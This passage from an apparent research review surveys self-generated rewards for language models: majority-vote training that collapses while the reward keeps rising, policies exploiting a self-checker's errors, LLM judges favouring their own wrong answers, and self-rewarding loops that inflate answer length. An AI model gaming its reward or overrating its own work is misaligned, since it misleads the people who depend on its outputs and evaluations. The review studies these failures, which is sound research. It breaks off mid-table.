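Training normally takes only a small step towards each round's optimum. He and colleagues proved that the probability of the initial majority answer still converges to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Like the guarantee by Fu and colleagues, this theorem is about confidence, not correctness. The proof covers majority voting on a single problem. For most confidence rewards the paper only sketches a proof, and self-certainty needs a separate argument.

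The assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training is most likely to hold when the model writes many solutions per problem. With 1,024 solutions to each of four problems, the majority answer never changed, and its share of the solutions rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 training steps. Most of the experiments used only eight solutions per problem, few enough that an answer with a probability of 0.35 can easily get more votes than one with a probability of 0.40.

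The derivation also measures each round's KL penalty from the previous round's policy, so the limit on movement shifts with the policy. If the reference model were always the original model, the wrong answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 0.64, however long training lasted. But this protection depends on a large $\beta$. The value He and colleagues tried was 0.005, at which the formula multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$ in a single round. In practice, adding the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

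### How training fails

He and colleagues ran most of their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of updates made with each set of solutions, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

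Training collapsed sooner when the vote included more solutions per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16, but with eight or fewer it did not collapse during the first pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer more consistently.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

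- Majority voting and self-certainty led to gradual decline.
- Probability led to very short solutions, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores 0.00003.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over tokens, so padding a solution with highly predictable text raises its score.

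To find out whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the two cases that improved, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's default answer was wrong.

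Some models lasted much longer than others under majority-vote training. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of Qwen trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Therefore, He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model to train. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones, so the test requires true answers, although they state that it does not.

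### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority-vote training can make a model more accurate than its original majority vote, as He and colleagues found. On one set of competition problems, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 1,024 solutions was right 50.8% of the time. After majority-vote training on those same problems, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. Training that only sharpened the answers to each problem separately could not have raised accuracy above the original majority vote.

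They also trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model came to agree with itself on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems. In a smaller test, training on any one of six problems whose top-rewarded solutions were mostly wrong taught the model to solve two other problems. The model's answers to those two had also changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so choosing them favoured a positive result.

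Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against studying problems one at a time, because each update adds together the gradients, or directions of parameter change, from every problem in the batch. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with wrong majority answers. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the gradients from other problems outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

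Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push in a common direction. If 100 wrong labels each push with a strength of 1 in unrelated directions, most of the effect cancels and the total is about 10. If they all push the same way, the total is 100. For large batches, Wilson and colleagues show that the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that true labels would give, approaches

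$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with a wrong label, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the true gradients. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the true gradients, respectively, point the same way across problems. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and $s_e = s_g$. The misdirected part is then 5% if $\rho_e$ is 1/36 of $\rho_g$, and 30% if the two alignments are equal.

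For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the errors were roughly 30 to 60 times less aligned than the true gradients, which is about the same low level of alignment as under random rewards. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true rewards. The update kept its direction when they flipped 30% of the rewards at random, but lost that direction when they flipped the same share by a fixed rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones.

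This explains the early gains better than the later collapse. Alignment during training was measured only over the first 20 steps, and training on true answers still gave better final results. Errors that initially differ between problems can become similar later. For instance, a push towards the answer "1" is much the same on every problem, so it accumulates instead of cancelling out.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how shared parameters could produce such a collapse. In his mathematical model, problems with different preferred answers can still amplify any small push they share, and collapse occurs only above a critical number of problems. He then applied majority-vote training to a small transformer. Removing the shared direction from its updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

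The number of problems also mattered in experiments by He and colleagues, who trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 updates each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only 30 competition problems. They suggest that the model soon agrees with itself on so few problems, which reduces the advantages to zero and stops the updates.

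A model's majority answers can be wrong even when the training set is small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, where almost all the majority answers were wrong. During training, agreement among the model's answers approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

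### Measuring and reducing the bias

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of a self-made reward. For the $i$-th of $G$ solutions to a problem, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^{*}$ the true reward, and $\tilde r_i$ what the reward would be if it were based only on the policy's own answers.

- Noise is the average error in the reward, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i|r_i-r_i^{*}|$.
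- Policy-reward coupling is $1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|$. It equals 1 when the policy alone determines the reward, as in ordinary majority voting.
- Skew compares rewards that are too low with rewards that are too high. It is the ratio of the total shortfall to the total excess, minus the ratio to be expected if errors were unrelated to correctness. A negative value means a tilt towards over-reward.

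In the worked example, majority voting gives the wrong reward to 75% of solutions at the start, because it rewards the 40% with the wrong majority answer and fails to reward the 35% that are right. After three fully optimised rounds, 97% of the rewards are wrong. A softer reward, equal to the share of solutions that give the same answer, has an average error of only 0.45 at the start if the remaining 25% of solutions all agree on one other answer. When the majority is right, however, the softer reward has the larger average error.

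To see which property causes the harm, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers (over-reward) did more harm than failing to reward right ones (under-reward). A right answer that goes unrewarded is reinforced less, but a wrong answer that is rewarded gets a positive advantage, so the update makes the mistake more likely. Coupling strengthened the effect of the vote, which helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

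Their remedy trains two models side by side and pools their votes, so that neither model's confidence alone determines the reward. The reward blends majority voting with the softer version, and gives majority voting more weight when confidence in the pooled votes is higher. A selection step also uses disagreement between the answers to limit how many confident mistakes enter the update. Finally, the researchers merge the two models into one.

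They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged the results over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy of a single answer | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Share of solutions that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
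| Two-model ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The ensemble's accuracy was 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) higher than that of the best earlier self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) lower than that of training on true answers. After training with any self-made reward in the table, including the ensemble's, the model could solve fewer problems in eight attempts than before training. Its single-attempt accuracy improved partly because it concentrated on fewer different answers. Only training on true answers improved both single-attempt and eight-attempt results.

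Votes from different models might be less likely to share a mistake than votes from a single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares other models' votes with a model's own by training the model on the solutions that match each. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the other models' votes raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark closest to the training data by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for its own votes. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, its own votes raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 9.0 points, compared with 8.5 points for the other models' votes.

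*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the majority vote but uses it for self-distillation. The teacher's prompt contains the majority answer instead of the correct solution that Kim and colleagues supplied. Accuracy rose by up to 12 points, and the trained model solved problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys further safeguards, such as discarding uncertain votes or intervening before a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched. These reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

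### When the model checks its own answers

He and colleagues contrast intrinsic rewards with external ones, such as running a program or a proof checker, whose reliability does not depend on the policy's confidence. In their own test of an external reward, the contrast is less clear because the model does the checking.

The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes a short calculation, so the generation-verification gap should be large.

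The model wrote an expression and then answered a second prompt, which told it to check the numbers, the operators and the result and to reply True or False. That verdict appears to have been the reward. The paper is ambiguous, because it also mentions a program with the true scoring rule in connection with computing rewards. But it describes the model's verdict as the "proxy reward used during training" and tracks how often the reward was accurate, which would make little sense if the program had set the reward. The program most likely measured accuracy and supplied true rewards in a comparison run.

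Trained on 4,000 puzzles, both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with trajectory-level entropy. The reward's accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the checker's mistakes. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

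The checker's errors come from the model in training, so its verdicts are not outside information. Unlike voting, this method doesn't reward a wrong expression merely for being common. But if the model consistently miscalculated a certain kind of expression, it would keep rewarding that mistake. Countdown also has exact rules and easy arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where checking is nearly as hard as solving.

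### Collapse from other causes

A model's success rate can rise and then collapse even when its reward comes from an external source, so this pattern alone does not prove that a self-generated reward is to blame. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to write programs, using rewards from an external grader that ran each program. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate climbed from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Success rates also rose and then collapsed in shorter runs with several random seeds, and KL penalties did not prevent the collapse.

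When majority-vote training collapses, the reward rises as accuracy falls, whereas in Lin's model both fell, so training was failing at its own objective. Shafayat and colleagues also had a direct control, in which the same model kept improving when trained on the true answers to the same problems, while majority-vote training collapsed.

Bad training problems are another possible cause. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in self-play, where a model invents its own training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a short Python program and an input as the proposer, then predicted the output as the solver. The solver's reward either depended on whether its prediction matched the program's actual output or equaled the share of 16 predictions that agreed with it. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either the actual output or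 the output the proposer had claimed.

In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one integer as its output. The final accuracies were:

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
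|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Execution | Execution | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Execution | On | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | On | 67% | 60% |
| Execution | Execution | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Execution | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Agreement | Execution | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the filter, all the Python runs collapsed, even those that rewarded the solver for matching the executed output. The proposer had started to write programs whose output changed between executions, so the solver had no stable right answer to learn. The tiny language does not allow such programs. In that language, solvers rewarded for matching the executed output stayed near the original accuracy, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Ambiguous problems also did harm in the Python runs,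 so only the tiny-language runs isolate the harm done by rewarding agreement.

In Python, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the solver that was rewarded for agreement collapse sooner. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner problems, which helped the solver learn more quickly to agree with itself.

They conclude that filtering the problems matters more for stability than the choice of reward, since agreement rewards worked well on the filtered problems. But the filter executes every program, so the training still uses outside information even though the rewards contain none. The runs may also have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted at most 700 steps, while majority-vote training took about 1,000 steps to collapse in He and colleagues' most stable setting.

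Pu and colleagues then let through a fraction of the rejected programs, using agreement rewards and the proposer's own claims. When they let 5% through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. When they let 40% through, accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.4%. A broader average that included easier and less closely related tasks was still 32.9%, slightly above its initial 31.3%, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the collapse.

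## Do language models judge their own answers fairly?

Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match. Essays, summaries and medical advice need a judge of quality, and developers often use a language model because people cost more. A model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it made while writing.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than comparable outputs from others. It is hard to measure because when a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's, its answers may actually be better.

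Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that the raw rate at which a judge favours its own family can be misleading. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers from those families. No model judged its own text, so the study measures preference for a judge's family. The Yi judge favoured Yi answers 7.6 points more often than the other three judges did (49.7% against 42.1%), although its rate looks neutral when taken alone.

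The support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$ can be written as

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ reflects how good the family's answers are on average and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge's particular liking for them. Comparing one judge's support for different families mixes the two terms. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4). Comparing different judges on the same family cancels $b_c$, and both biases come out at 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points.

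### Checkable answers and gold judges

Tasks with known answers allow a more direct test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The judges saw each pair in both orders because order can strongly affect the verdict. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

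The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. In mathematics, when exactly one answer was correct and the largest Qwen or Llama model chose its own, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. On the other two tasks, it was right 81% to 89% of the time. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's right one, it still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models tended to make this mistake more often than weaker ones.

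These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 problems, exactly one of the two answers to each problem is correct, and the judge's own answer is correct on 95. If the judge chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96% of those choices are correct, yet it fails to recognise its mistake four times out of five. Fair judging would be most useful on those five problems, since the model already answers the other 95 correctly.

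Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with those of "gold judges", a panel of three models unrelated to those under test. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its own answer minus the share in which the panel preferred that answer. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had not overrated itself. The panel is an imperfect standard, however, as it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items.

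By this measure, larger models were much fairer. When the untuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers and their own, the smaller model overrated itself by 21.6 points and the larger by 0.4. Among Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1.

But a judge can score high on this measure because it judges poorly rather than because it favours its own answers. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer in half of all comparisons. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of them, it appears to overrate itself by 40 percentage points.

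### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by adding a control group. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival, and measured the probability that the judge chose the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

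Across 37,448 evaluation pairs from reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline, which is how often a judge chooses another model's inferior answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own inferior answers to open-ended instructions with a probability of 49.8%, but it was just as likely to choose another model's inferior answers, so it was in effect choosing at random.

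The average conceals a clear trend with size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge:

| Judge's parameters | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

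The largest model made few mistakes, so its row is based on only 50 questions. The excess also varies by model family. It was 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.9 for Gemma-2-27B. Still, the table helps reconcile the earlier findings. Small models make many poor judgments, which can look like self-preference, while some large models judge well overall but actually favor their own wrong answers.

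A model can have that weakness without recognizing its own answers. If it misunderstood a question while answering, it may misunderstand it again while judging, and its own answer will then fit the misunderstanding better than another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by restricting the control group to answers with the same error as the judge's own answer. The findings were similar but less precise.

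### Measurements on newer models

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on yes-or-no criteria. In the programming test, the judge read a program and decided whether it would pass each of 5,685 tests, and running the program gave the true answer. For tests that a program failed, the researchers compared how often the judge wrongly passed its own programs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

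GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program it had written as one written by another model. This ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several others. GPT-5's large ratio could come from a small number of errors, because it rarely passed other models' failing programs.

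GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained its failures. Programs that are hard for every judge to assess therefore can't explain the ratio, but some programs may be hard for GPT-5 in particular because of a misunderstanding it had when writing them.

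The bias also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on more subjective criteria. GPT-5 scored its own answers more than four points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference.

Some models underrate their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests. They then asked each of the 20 to choose between its own answer and another model's that had scored within a quarter of a point of it on a ten-point scale, showing each pair in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat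 chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

The baseline uses pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. Since each pair counts once in each direction, the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge kept its verdict when the order changed. It therefore corrects for order effects but not for the judge's taste in answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to cover both. A judge that writes in bullet points and prefers them would still appear to favour itself.

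*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style from the comparison. Ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ideas. They then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others. But most judges agreed on which models chose well, and two judges barely distinguished between the selections, with at least 81% of their scores on every criterion falling on two neighbouring values. After the study excluded those two judges and adjusted for the quality of the selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

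A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges apparently did not use this information.

Chae and colleagues found that all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. They matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the first label and 4.50 with the second, while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

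### Recognition, familiarity and shared training

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models could identify their own news summaries and preferred them. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models that were better at recognising their own writing showed more bias, and that fine-tuning increased both. However, when Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment with their control group, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

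When language models seem to recognise their own writing, they may largely be judging its quality. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on four kinds of text. Asked which of two texts it had written, a model tended to claim the better one, so it was nearly always right when the other author was much weaker but did worse than chance when the other author was much stronger. Across models, success at recognising their own text was closely correlated with how often they preferred it.

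Recognition may still contribute to self-preference. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own text, and the models then preferred that text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points in pairwise comparisons. The result shows that recognition training can cause self-preference, but it doesn't establish that ordinary self-preference comes from recognition.

Familiarity is another possible cause. Text from a judge's own model family usually has lower perplexity, meaning that the judge assigns its words higher probability. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability that they gave tokens from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because familiar text may also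 share the judge's style or line of reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively manner, with little change to their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting removed more than half of the measured bias in both cases.

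Training two different models on the same data also reduced both models' measured self-preference. This may be because their answers became more alike, which would make it harder for each model to favour its own but would not necessarily make it a more accurate judge. Judges may also favour other models trained on text that the judges generated, according to research cited by Pombal and colleagues.

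### Style bias in reward models

Reward models, which score answers numerically instead of writing a verdict, can also favour the style of particular models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models using 4,800 answers to realistic user requests. For each answer, they compared the probability one language model assigned to the text with the probabilities assigned by a panel of others. An answer to which Qwen assigns an unusually high probability, for instance, counts as Qwen-like. They repeated this for ten language models and checked whether the reward rose or fell as answers more closely resembled each model's style.

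The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some language models. Squaring these figures gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in reward rankings is associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. Some styles raised the reward and others lowered it. The correlation alone can't show how much of this association is unfair, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better answers.

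Fein and colleagues reduced simpler biases, such as those related to length, by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracked the bias and subtracting it. They classify sensitivity to model style as resistant to this correction because it is entangled with the answer's content. A policy trained with such a reward model could raise its score by imitating the favoured style.

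### Repeated self-critique

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, often several times. Its parameters stay fixed, so any bias can build up only through the text. Wenda Xu and colleagues, in a 2024 paper subtitled "LLM Amplifies Self-Bias in Self-Refinement", described the danger that a model can rate its answer higher with each revision even if the answer is no better.

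Even unbiased scoring errors can lead a model to overrate the answers it keeps. Suppose a model writes two drafts that both deserve a 6, but scores one at 5 and the other at 7. If it keeps the higher-scoring draft, it overrates that draft by one point. Over further rounds, it will tend to keep whichever revisions it overrates most. A consistent bias toward its own style would make it overrate its answers even more.

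The labels tested by Chae and colleagues matter here because when a model revises its own draft, the prompt usually shows who wrote it. This could lead the model to score the draft higher and be less likely to change it. But a model may also accept its own criticism too readily. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed an argument to the model itself than when the same argument was anonymous. The effect appeared in all seven models and was largest in those of moderate ability. More frequent revision is not necessarily an improvement, because a change can also make a correct answer wrong.

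Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and models trained for long reasoning did best. The relative improvement was greater in mathematics and programming than on factual questions, perhaps because a judge can solve a mathematics problem again but can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

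Other tests were less favourable to reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference inconsistently and increased the bias of Qwen models. Reasoning could make a judge better at rejecting wrong answers from any model without removing its extra leniency towards its own. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on a test of following instructions. In the gold-judge experiment, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. However, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model built on the same base, overrated itself by only 0.6 points.

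### Attempts to remove the bias

Hiding the author's name is easy and keeps labels from influencing the judge, but the judge may still favor its own style or share the answer's misunderstandings. The format of the judgment also matters. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored a single answer or checked it against separate criteria.

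Yang and colleagues nevertheless used a form of direct comparison to reduce the bias. The judge compared the two answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer preferred on most of the criteria won. They report that this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among strongly biased models.

Another approach is to combine judges from different families. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but some bias remained. Panels can't remove a bias that all their members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

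Barzdukas and colleagues tried to change the judge's internal activity. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which choices were justified. The researchers then added a fixed vector to the judge's activations, a technique called steering, and counted how many verdicts changed. For comparison, they tried a warning in the prompt and fine-tuning with DPO. These are the results, with the two steering vectors built from comparisons that hid authorship:

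| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of the other summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

An ideal method would score 100% in the first column and zero in the other two. Steering corrected nearly all the unjustified choices, but the averaged vector mostly made the judge reject its own summaries, good or bad. The optimised vector reversed about half of the correct verdicts. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified choices but wrongly changed far fewer of the other verdicts.

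## What happens when a model trains on its own judgements?

Overrating an answer during an evaluation produces one wrong score, but a model that trains on its own scores learns to write more of what it overrated, and the updated model then judges the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built this loop on purpose in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A reward model trained on human preferences normally stays frozen while the policy improves, which limits how much the policy can learn from it. A policy that scores its own answers might get better at judging as its writing improves.

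### The self-rewarding method

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model, and two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The first set held 3,200 requests with highly ranked human answers. The second held 1,630 examples for training the model to judge answers, each containing an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. People had only ranked the answers, so an early version of the model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that matched the human rankings. They then used ordinary fine-tuning on both sets to produce the first model, M1.

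Each round of self-rewarding then had five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer three times against a rubric worth up to five points, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Ties are dropped.
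5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

The first of the paper's three iterations is the fine-tuning on human data. Only M2 and M3 come from self-rewarding, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively. The process also used some outside information, because Claude 2, another company's model, was used to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop.

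The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
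| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model became a slightly better judge without seeing any more judging examples, but most of its skill came from people. A version trained without the 1,630 human-ranked judging examples agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it by another 3.0.

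Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had tried one model for a few rounds, had not evaluated safety, and did not know whether reward hacking could occur. They also noted that the longer answers might explain part of the improvement. Llama 2 is now several generations old, and the experiment matters mostly because other groups went on to repeat the loop for longer with newer, smaller models.

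### Longer answers

Suppose a judge gives long answers slightly higher scores than they deserve. The best-scoring of several answers will then tend to be longer than the worst-scoring, so training on such pairs with DPO will make long answers more likely. In the next round the candidates will tend to be longer, and the judge will again favor the longer ones.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports two win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with ordinary self-rewarding. One of them, the length-controlled win rate, is statistically adjusted to reduce the effect of response length on the verdict.

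| Rounds | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
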